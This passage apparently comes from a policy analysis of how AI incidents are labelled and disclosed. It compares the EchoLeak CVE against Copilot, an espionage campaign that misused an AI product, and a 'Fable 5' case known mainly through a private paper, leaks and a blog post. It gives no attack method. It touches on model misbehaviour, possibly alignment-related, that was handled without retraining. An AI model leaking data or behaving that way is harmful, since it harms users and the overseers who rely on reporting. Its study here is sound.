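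The label seems to have made more difference to what outsiders can check. EchoLeak has a public CVE entry and two severity scores with the reasoning broken down. The espionage campaign has a detailed narrative from the company whose product the attackers used. For Fable 5, the central document is a private research paper, which the public learned about through a blog post, leaks to reporters and statements by the parties. A CVE-style entry could have shown what the researchers asked the model to do and which other models did the same, though it wouldn't have ended the dispute.

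None of the companies reported retraining its model in response. This fits the idea that developers prefer to change the system around a model when they need a quick fix. But nobody treated any of these cases as mainly an alignment problem, so we can't tell from them whether that label would have led to retraining. Microsoft also relied on OpenAI's models for Copilot, which would have made retraining harder to arrange.

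These cases are also unusual because each became international news and senior people had strong reasons to deal with it. A label is more likely to matter for a routine report with no known victim, when an employee has to decide which queue it belongs in. Companies publish almost nothing about such reports.
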